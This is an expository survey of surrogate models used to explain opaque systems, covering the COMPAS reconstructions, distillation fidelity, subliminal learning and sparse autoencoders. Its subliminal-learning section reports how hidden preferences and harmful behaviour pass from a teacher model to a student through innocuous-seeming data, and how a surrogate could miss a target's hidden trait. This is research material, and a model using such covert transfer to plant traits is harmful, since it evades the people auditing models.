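$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=-1.526+0.477\,(\text{Black})+1.308\,(\text{under 25})-1.356\,(\text{over 45})+0.269\,(\text{priors})+\dots$$

The remaining terms covered sex, the seriousness of the charge, other racial groups and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for these factors.

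That percentage matches the coefficients for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. Under the regression, his chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black, which is 45% higher. With five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.4%, which is 26% higher. The headline figure therefore does not apply to everyone, even though the coefficient for race is the same in both cases.

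Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate and objects that ProPublica used it to accuse COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to predict scores that COMPAS calculated without it. Rudin is right that the race coefficient doesn't show that the COMPAS formula used race. However, ProPublica presented the regression as a test for racial disparities in the scores. The regression also included reoffending over the following two years, which COMPAS could not have known, so it was never a plausible copy of the calculation.

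ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias under its own definition of fairness, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US courts, attributed the finding to faulty statistics. ProPublica's figures also show that people with higher scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white. Rudin and colleagues add that a model using only age would look as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. These arguments are about which comparison is fair, which people can debate without knowing how COMPAS works.

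### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the formula itself. They rejected two assumptions about age: the guide's, that the score falls by the same amount every year, and ProPublica's, that age matters only through three broad groups. (In the preprint, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) had said that ProPublica assumed a straight line. The published regression shows otherwise, and the 2020 version corrects this.)

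Their method uses the lowest score at each age. Suppose the score is the sum of an age term and other terms that are never negative. A 30-year-old with no criminal history and no other risk factors then gets the age term alone, and every other 30-year-old scores higher. The lowest score at each age is therefore the age term, even if the researcher doesn't know what the other terms contain. An ordinary regression would instead attribute to age the effect of any missing feature correlated with it.

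If the guide's formula were right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. They lay on a curve. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people whose ages looked wrong, then fitted joined line segments to the scores of 100 people with no known risk factors. For the general score at age a, they obtained

$$f(a)=\begin{cases}-0.056a-0.181 & \text{up to age } 33.27\\-0.033a-0.961 & \text{from } 33.27 \text{ to } 49.82\\-0.021a-1.534 & \text{from age } 49.82.\end{cases}$$

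The violent score falls with age by 0.205 points a year until about age 22 and by 0.026 points a year after about 48. On that curve, an 18-year-old scores 0.92 points more than a 24-year-old with the same record. ProPublica's regression gave both the same age effect because it put everyone under 25 in one group. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white defendants. If that was also true within the age groups, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of youth to race.

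The reconstruction assumes that, at most ages, at least one person has the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could not check this for the subscales on work, education and drugs. If nearly all 18-year-olds get extra points for having little work history, the lowest score at 18 includes those points, and the age curve is too steep at the youngest ages, where it matters most. The curve also cannot separate the effect of age from that of age at first arrest, because the people used to fit it were first arrested at their current age.

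### What the reconstruction implies about race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each raw score and trained four kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. The table gives the root mean square error, so lower is better.

| Score | Race included? | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | no | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
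| General | yes | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Violent | no | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violent | yes | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are known. For every model that used race, they had found another that did nearly as well without it. So the fact that a model using race predicts the scores well does not show that COMPAS uses race.

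The remaining difference may not be negligible. Adding race as an input lowered the error in all eight comparisons, by 2% to 3%, and a small fall in error can go with a noticeable gap between groups. The linear model's error on the general score fell from 0.573 to 0.562. If race divides defendants into two groups, a rough calculation shows that a fall of this size requires an average gap of at least 0.22 points between otherwise similar members of the two groups. On the reconstructed curve, that equals the effect of being four years younger. The gap could come from the missing subscales, which Rudin and colleagues expect to be highly correlated with race. The formula may therefore produce different scores for Black and white defendants with the same age and record, even if it contains no term for race.

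Rudin and colleagues also found that COMPAS scores depend surprisingly little on criminal history. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible violence score. They suspect a data entry error, because under their assumptions a long record cannot produce such a low score. But their assumptions may be wrong instead, and the public data cannot show which explanation is correct.

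*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers the main points of Northpointe's 2020 response. The company said the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners and that variable transformations were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured. Northpointe also pointed out that their check for leftover age effects always included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age and could hide such effects. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a dependence on age at first arrest and found none.

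Northpointe's most useful correction was that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin's team switched to arrests, a clearer lower limit appeared in the plot of scores against criminal history. The weak dependence on criminal history they had reported may therefore have come partly from counting charges.

### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, start from the same difficulty: the auditor has scores, real outcomes and some of the features, but cannot query the target. They train two transparent models on the same people and features. The mimic model learns to predict the COMPAS score, and the outcome model learns to predict whether the person reoffended. Both have the form

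$$g(y)=h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i\ne j}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where y is the prediction, g puts it on a suitable scale, each hᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each hᵢⱼ captures how two features act together. Because the terms add up, an auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's and see where the scores treat age differently from the outcomes.

Neither transparent model has to share an architecture with COMPAS, but the two must share one with each other. Otherwise, a difference between their curves could come from their differing architectures.

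Tan and colleagues tried the method on targets whose inputs they knew. For a published score used to predict whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon, the mimic recovered the exact weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to every other feature. For a Chicago police score, they supplied 16 features, eight of which the police said they used. The mimic gave no importance to the other eight, including race and sex, although some of them helped the outcome model predict shootings. So a surrogate can identify which features a secret model uses, at least when the data include them.

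On COMPAS, the number of prior offences affected predicted risk similarly in the mimic and outcome models. But the mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes supported. It also overestimated the risk for women. For defendants aged 18 and 19, the mimic model predicted low risk, while the outcome model predicted a risk near its highest.

That last result conflicts with Rudin and colleagues' curve, which gives the youngest defendants the most points for age. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so the mimic had few examples to learn from at those ages. Rudin and colleagues also object more broadly that a mimic can use age as a proxy for survey answers missing from its inputs.

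Tan and colleagues had already devised a test for missing features. Suppose COMPAS uses a record of drug abuse that the auditor lacks, and drug abuse makes reoffending more likely. For people with such a record, the mimic will tend to mispredict the COMPAS score, and the outcome model will tend to mispredict whether they reoffend. If key features are missing, the sizes of the two models' errors should therefore be correlated across the dataset.

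For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three targets, the intervals included zero or came within 0.01 of it. The COMPAS correlation is small, but other results support the same conclusion. The mimic's typical error was about 2 points on the 10-point scale, enough to turn a low score of 4 into a medium score of 6, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so more data of the same kind apparently would not have helped much.

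A result near zero would have been less informative. The test detects a missing feature only if the target uses it and it helps predict the outcome. If COMPAS gave points for something irrelevant to reoffending, the mimic's errors would grow but the outcome model's would not. A result near zero could therefore falsely reassure an auditor looking for unjustified inputs.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

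Rudin concludes from cases like this one that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so if people could read it, the original would not be a black box. Any explanation simpler than a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. Because users do not know where, Rudin argues that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

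She calls a model a "black box" if it is either too complicated to follow or secret, but the argument only works for complicated models. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. A surrogate for such a model could be both exact and readable, like the mimic of the New York score. The COMPAS surrogates were inaccurate mainly because their builders lacked the inputs.

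Rudin would prefer to replace COMPAS with a model anyone can read. One such model predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. She reports that rules this simple are about as accurate as COMPAS. That is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but the rules predict arrests rather than COMPAS scores, so a defendant who received a COMPAS score of 8 cannot use them to find out why.

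Some philosophers deny that being wrong somewhere makes a surrogate untrustworthy. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not historically required models to be strictly true. Scientists deliberately distort their models, a practice philosophers call idealisation. A physicist may treat gas molecules as points that exert no force on one another and still explain why pressure rises when the gas is heated. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, likewise argues that a surrogate can provide understanding without matching its target perfectly or using a similar algorithm. Other philosophers reply that the false parts of an idealised model are merely convenient and that any understanding comes from the true parts.

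The physicist can rely on the simplification because she knows roughly when it fails, for instance at very high pressure. A surrogate can be defended in the same way if its builder knows how it differs from the target and has reason to think the difference does not affect the question being asked. ProPublica deliberately simplified age into three groups. This does little harm when testing whether younger defendants get higher scores, but it can seriously distort a test of whether race affects the score independently of age, because any age effect the groups miss may show up as an effect of race. Judging the size of that error requires a better estimate of how COMPAS treats age.

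The missing subscales do not count as idealisations, because nobody chose to leave them out or knows how much they matter. Tan and colleagues' test gives evidence that something is missing, but it does not identify what is missing or which of the mimic's curves are distorted as a result. Rudin's distrust of the surrogates is therefore justified on the question of race, but because the inputs are unknown, not because the models are simple.

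Rudin and colleagues' age curve is a simplified surrogate with unknown errors, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify it. It was still good enough to cast doubt on the formula in the guide, and Northpointe's reply about variable transformations supports them on that point. Their claim about race has no comparable support. Checking it would require the weights and the defendants' answers about work, education and drugs. Northpointe says every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the risk variables and the scoring process, but defendants and outside researchers do not.

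## Neural networks trained to copy another network

The researchers who rebuilt the COMPAS score lacked its formula and many of its inputs. A developer who trains one neural network to copy another usually has much more access to the original. The copy can have the same architecture, training data and even starting weights, so researchers can add these one at a time and measure the effect of each. Sharing all three does surprisingly little to make the two networks give the same answers. However, a copy that starts from the same weights can acquire behaviors of the original that nobody intended to transfer.

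### How distillation works

In distillation, the original network is the teacher and the copy is the student. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label and then converts the logits into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits by a number τ, the temperature. If z is the list of logits, the probability of label j is

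$$p_j(\tau)=\frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives a photograph logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and under 1%. At a temperature of 4, they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The true label records only that the photograph shows a cat, while the softened probabilities also show that the teacher ranks "dog" well above "lorry". The student learns from a weighted sum of two losses:

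$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}=-\tau^2\sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}}(\tau)\,\log p_j^{\text{student}}(\tau).$$

The first is the ordinary penalty for giving the true label a low probability, and the second grows as the student's probabilities move away from the teacher's. Raising the temperature shrinks the second loss's effect on the weights by a factor of τ², so the formula multiplies that loss by τ².

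Hinton and colleagues wanted small, accurate models. They found that a small student model typically cannot match its teacher exactly, and that erring towards the correct answer helps. Someone who wants to explain the teacher should instead set α, the weight on the true labels, to zero, because those labels pull the student away from the teacher's mistakes.

A student network's accuracy does not prove that it copied much from its teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reviews evidence that part of the benefit of distillation comes from regularisation. Softened labels discourage overconfident predictions, which can improve a network whether or not it resembles its teacher.

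### Students with the teacher's own architecture

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often students gave the same top label as their teachers. They set α to zero and, in many of their experiments, gave the student the same architecture as the teacher. Such a student could in principle match the teacher perfectly, because it could have the same weights.

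In one experiment with a small network, the student copied its teacher almost exactly. The teacher was LeNet-5, an early image classifier, trained on 200 handwritten digits. After distillation on the full set of 60,000 digits and a large collection of other handwritten characters, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

They then tried ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 possible labels. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they added artificial images to the training set. When the distillation set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the student fails to copy the teacher. As agreement rose, the student's accuracy fell.

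Even the agreement Stanton and colleagues found between student and teacher overstates how much the student copied, because accurate networks agree on many cases anyway. They therefore distilled other students from a separate teacher and compared them with the first teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the students trained on its outputs did.

They tested several possible causes:

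- **Capacity.** Larger students agreed with their teachers hardly any better. Students with the teacher's own architecture already had enough capacity, so a shortage of it could not be the main problem.
- **Type of network and task.** Agreement was also low for another family of image networks (VGG), on the larger ImageNet collection and on film reviews.
- **Amount of data.** The best way of altering the training images to create more examples gave 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks. Ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% at the same temperature.
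- **Choice of data.** They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled students on either half. Students that used the half the teacher had not seen agreed with it more but were less accurate. Agreement peaked at about 85%.

In the last result, the surrogate matched the teacher less closely when trained on the teacher's own training data than on fresh data of the same kind. This is likely because a network gets most of its own training examples right, so its outputs on them reveal few of its mistakes. Training on both halves gave the best results, so the original data still helped when combined with fresh data.

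The main obstacle was optimisation. Students often disagreed with their teachers even on the images used for distillation. With 50,000 artificial images in the set, a student with the same architecture as the teacher matched the teacher on only 95% of the training images, and on only 60% with the heaviest image alterations. Training for longer was not a practical remedy. In a simpler test with ResNet-20, training agreement rose only from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

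Stanton and colleagues next moved the student's starting point towards the teacher. If θₜ is the teacher's finished weights and θᵣ a set of random weights, the student started from

$$\theta_s=\lambda\,\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_r.$$

At λ = 0.25 or below, training ended in a poor solution that disagreed with the teacher. At λ = 0.375, which starts the student closer to the teacher's weights, agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%. A student can therefore copy its teacher if it starts close enough to the teacher's weights, but only someone who already has those weights can start it there.

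Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before training made no measurable difference to its answers. It agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% when it started from unrelated random weights. With the shared starting weights, the two networks' activations were slightly more alike at each of the three stages compared, but these increases in similarity were smaller than the usual variation between trials.

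Later work supports the central finding. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the dataset size and found that students with the teacher's architecture never fully agreed with the teacher, although students that agreed more tended to gain more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made student language models more like their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that agreement was only weakly related to how well the students performed.

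### How far two training runs differ

Part of the gap between teacher and student would exist between any two networks, because training involves chance. It starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order, and runs on graphics chips that don't always produce identical results. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, measured how much each source of chance matters. They repeatedly trained networks with the same architecture and settings on the same labelled pictures of clothing, and counted how often the networks agreed.

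| Inputs | Same starting weights and order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to cause errors | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Fixing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, did not make the networks agree any more often. With both fixed, the networks still disagreed on 6.3% of test images, even though the chips' arithmetic was the only remaining source of randomness.

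On this task, a surrogate that matches 93% of the target's answers is as close to it as a second network trained with the same architecture, data and settings would be. On noise, the training runs disagreed on more than a third of inputs, so an analyst can learn little from a surrogate made by repeating the training about how the target treats inputs unlike the training data.

Knowing the architecture may still help someone who has less of the other information. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), a paper on stealing networks by querying them, cites earlier work showing that this knowledge raises the copy's fidelity, though attackers can sometimes copy a network without it.

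### Subliminal learning

Fidelity measures agreement on the task that both networks perform. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also acquire traits of its teacher that have nothing to do with the task, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment used language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed:

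1. The researchers instruct a language model to love cats. This is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same language model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. This student never receives the instruction about cats.
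5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Some student models name cats far more often after training than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They also transmitted harmful behaviour this way, and used computer code and written reasoning as training data in place of numbers.

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the original experiments, so independent replications rely on open models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the animal result in Qwen and extended it to politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. The effect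 was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students, including those whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers, became less likely to name the animal their teacher loved.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard introduction as in training, but in only 13% without it. Before training, it named wolves in 9%.

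Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a preference passed to the student in Pythia-160M, a small research model, even when they trained all its weights. Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA may explain much of the behaviour of the larger chat models.

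Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, but it did barely better than guessing. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced the effect to a few positions in the text, where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Students trained only on those positions still acquired the trait.

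### The digit classifier and the one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a handwritten-digit classifier small enough to analyse. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to reproduce only the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, so its training includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

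The student nevertheless learns to classify digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times and got an average accuracy of 55%, ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, report that in this experiment the effect requires shared initial weights.

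A network with one adjustable weight w shows why. Its digit output is 2w and its auxiliary output is 3w. Teacher and student both start at w = 1. Training on digits moves the teacher to w = 1.1, which raises its digit output from 2 to 2.2 and its auxiliary output from 3 to 3.3. The student can reproduce 3.3 only by moving to w = 1.1, so its digit output also rises to 2.2. A student whose auxiliary output is −3w can reproduce 3.3 only by moving to w = −1.1. It then matches the teacher's auxiliary output exactly, but its digit output is −2.2, the opposite of the teacher's.

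Cloud and colleagues proved a general result for one small step of training. It can be outlined as follows, in steps similar to those of Li and colleagues' own derivation. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, f(x; θ) the outputs that the student copies and L the loss that the teacher learns from. The teacher takes one small step of size ε in the direction Δ that reduces L fastest:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta,\qquad \Delta=-\nabla L(\theta_0).$$

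Let J(x) be the matrix that records how much each copied output responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's step changes its outputs on an input x by about εJ(x)Δ. The student, still at θ₀, takes a step of size η that reduces the average squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is approximately

$$\theta_S-\theta_0\approx\eta\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\Delta.$$

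Multiplying the student's step by the slope of the teacher's loss gives the effect on that loss:

$$L(\theta_S)-L(\theta_0)\approx\nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta_S-\theta_0)=-\eta\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\big]\le 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student's step never makes it worse at the teacher's task. The step makes the student better unless the teacher's step left the copied outputs unchanged on every input. The inputs can be anything, including noise. If the student had started from different parameters, its matrix J would differ from the teacher's, the product of the two factors would no longer be a squared length, and the step could make the student better or worse.

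The theorem covers only the direction of one very small step. It doesn't predict how far the student will go or guarantee that later steps also help. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared, throughout training, the direction that best copied the auxiliary outputs with the direction that best improved digit classification. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the copying direction pointed slightly towards better classification on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from every step, the student copied the auxiliary outputs as well as before but classified only 10% of digits correctly. In this experiment, the alignment described by the theorem therefore caused the transfer.

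Students that share their teacher's starting weights do not always acquire what the teacher later learned. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then taught copies of them to confuse trousers with sandals. These copies were the teachers. Students started from the original networks and learned only to match the teachers' digit outputs on images of digits. Students with a convolutional architecture, which is common for images, did not acquire the confusion. Small fully connected students acquired it at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider ones at lower rates. The students shared their teachers' architecture, original weights and digit data, but the digit outputs contained little information about what the teachers had learned about clothing.

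This also helps explain why shared initial weights mattered so much for the digit classifier but made no difference to the answers of Stanton and colleagues' student networks. A network can learn from the label "cat" whatever its starting weights, because the label means the same thing for every network. A meaningless auxiliary output, however, contains information about digits only in relation to the weights that produced it.

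### Transfer between different base models

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for some transfer, at least for one small step, but not that it is necessary. Cloud and colleagues' experiments suggested that it might be, because traits generally did not pass through number sequences when the teacher and student were built from different pretrained base models.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's preference for cats shifts which numbers it generates in a way that depends on arbitrary details of its internal structure, and that only a student with the same details can acquire the preference from those numbers.

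Later experiments have found weaker transfer between different models, and sometimes none. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of a skill, counting the letters in words. A Qwen student gained up to 32.5 percentage points from a more capable Qwen teacher. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron could reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

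Tang and colleagues separately tested the properties that "the same model" combines. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with versions that differ only in their initial weights or their training data. They found that some published Pythia models, supposedly with different initial weights, had started from the same ones, so they trained new versions. The table shows how often a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those successful runs.

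| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
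| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer succeeded more often than chance in every row, so it does not strictly require any of these shared properties. But it was far stronger within the same model. Sharing only the initial weights preserved a small part of the effect, and in OLMo it helped slightly less than sharing the data. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that teacher and student start fine-tuning from the same weights. Two Pythia models that began pretraining with the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order have different weights by the time fine-tuning starts.

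Some of the transfer between different models may come from a signal that any model can learn. Tang and colleagues counted how often a Pythia teacher generated each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on these numbers still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo, the figure was 5% to 36%. In similar experiments on larger chat models, Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so small models may not be a good guide to larger ones. Some of the strongest transfer between Pythia models also required training the students for so long that they became worse at ordinary text.

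Transfer between models is much easier when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, as in Hinton and colleagues' method, than when it learns only from the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the preference passed openly, however, because the probabilities included those for the word "bear". In a related test, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M once they removed animal names from the comparison. Traits may also pass more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies that transmitted preferences between model families using prose, after the researchers had filtered out explicit mentions of those preferences.

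A surrogate built on a different base model could therefore miss a trait that its target has. Suppose an analyst trains the surrogate on thousands of harmless-looking outputs from a target with a hidden preference. The surrogate might reproduce them well without acquiring the preference, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the target had none. This is an inference, since these experiments measured what students acquired and did not use the students to explain their teachers.

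Using the same base model would reduce the risk but not remove it, as the Ministral students and the convolutional networks show. The analyst might learn more by studying the outputs directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searched for a prompt that would account for a teacher's numbers, and approximately recovered the teacher's instruction even from numbers that barely changed the Llama students trained on them. In those cases, the data contained evidence of the trait that the student failed to pick up.

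### Do students inherit reasons as well as answers?

Traits are still facts about behaviour, and to be useful as an explanation, a student also needs to reach its answers in the same way as its teacher. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether student image classifiers locate objects in the same way as their teachers, whether the same deliberately misleading images fool both, and whether both ignore the same changes to an image. They found that distillation can pass on all three properties, even though students aren't explicitly trained to have any of them.

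This is compatible with Stanton and colleagues' results, because a student can be more like its teacher than an unrelated network is and still disagree with it on a fifth of test images. The kinds of similarity that Ojha and colleagues studied are also better evidence of shared reasons than matching labels are. If the same small alteration fools two networks, both are probably sensitive to the same details of the image. But an analyst cannot conclude from a general tendency to become more similar that a particular answer from the student has the same cause as the teacher's.

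Two language models can write the same justification for an answer but compute the answer differently, so similar written reasoning doesn't establish that a student computes its answers as its teacher does. The *Fidelity Paradox* paper compared the reasoning that teacher and student wrote out by measuring how similar their responses were in wording and meaning, and found that distillation increased the similarity. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a student's wording became more like that of its biased teacher even when both chose the same image, but warns that this may not show a transfer of the teacher's reasoning.

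A developer can also train for matching reasons directly. Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, had students learn from their teachers' explanations, which scored groups of features, as well as from their predictions. These students substantially outperformed ordinary distilled students of similar complexity. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) also proposes adding explanations to distillation. A simple loss of this kind adds the distance between the two models' attributions, A(x), to the usual distillation loss:

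$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}+\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\big(A_{\text{teacher}}(x_i),\,A_{\text{student}}(x_i)\big).$$

The number β sets the weight of the explanations. The second term resembles ShapGAP, but developers use it to train the student rather than to evaluate it afterwards.

For the bank that approves loans by income, this could prevent the surrogate from using postcode. If income and postcode led to the same decision for every applicant, the ordinary distillation loss would be the same for both rules. But when SHAP fills in unknown features at random from the whole population, it credits only the feature that each model uses, so the second term of the loss would penalise the postcode surrogate on every applicant.

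This works only as well as the attribution method does. If SHAP filled in unknown features from similar applicants instead, both models would get the same attributions and the penalty would be zero. A student trained to match one kind of attribution also has to pass a different test before anyone can claim that it shares the teacher's reasons, because it was trained to pass the first. Chowdhury and colleagues' results are about performance, so they don't settle whether the students explain their teachers better.

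A student can match its teacher's attributions without following the same internal steps, as the adding programs show. To follow those steps, it has to match the teacher's intermediate results. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* describes a line of methods, dating from 2015, that train students to reproduce a teacher's hidden representations, its attention patterns or the relations it computes between examples. These methods make the student match only the parts of the teacher that the developer selects, so it may compute everything else differently.

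## Sparse replacement models built from the target's own activations

A student network that matches its teacher's hidden representations is still as hard to read as the teacher. So researchers in mechanistic interpretability keep most of the target and replace some of its components with sparser, more readable ones fitted to the target's activations. The result, called a replacement model, has more in common with its target than a decision tree or a distilled student does, but it can still produce the same output through a different computation.

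### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The obvious unit to study in a network is the neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It takes a list x of the target's activations, converts it into a much longer list a in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from that list. In a standard version,

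$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty that pushes training towards few active features. A newer version, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of a. Researchers work out what a feature represents mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

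Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the target represents law as the direction (1, 0) and medicine as (0, 1). A text about a medical negligence case produces the activation (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder can rebuild this from its law and medicine features at 0.71 each, with a sparsity penalty of 1.42λ, or from one "medical law" feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of λ. With enough such texts in the training data, the autoencoder will tend to learn this third feature, although the target has only two. The preference for sparse descriptions comes from the researcher and may not match how the target represents information.

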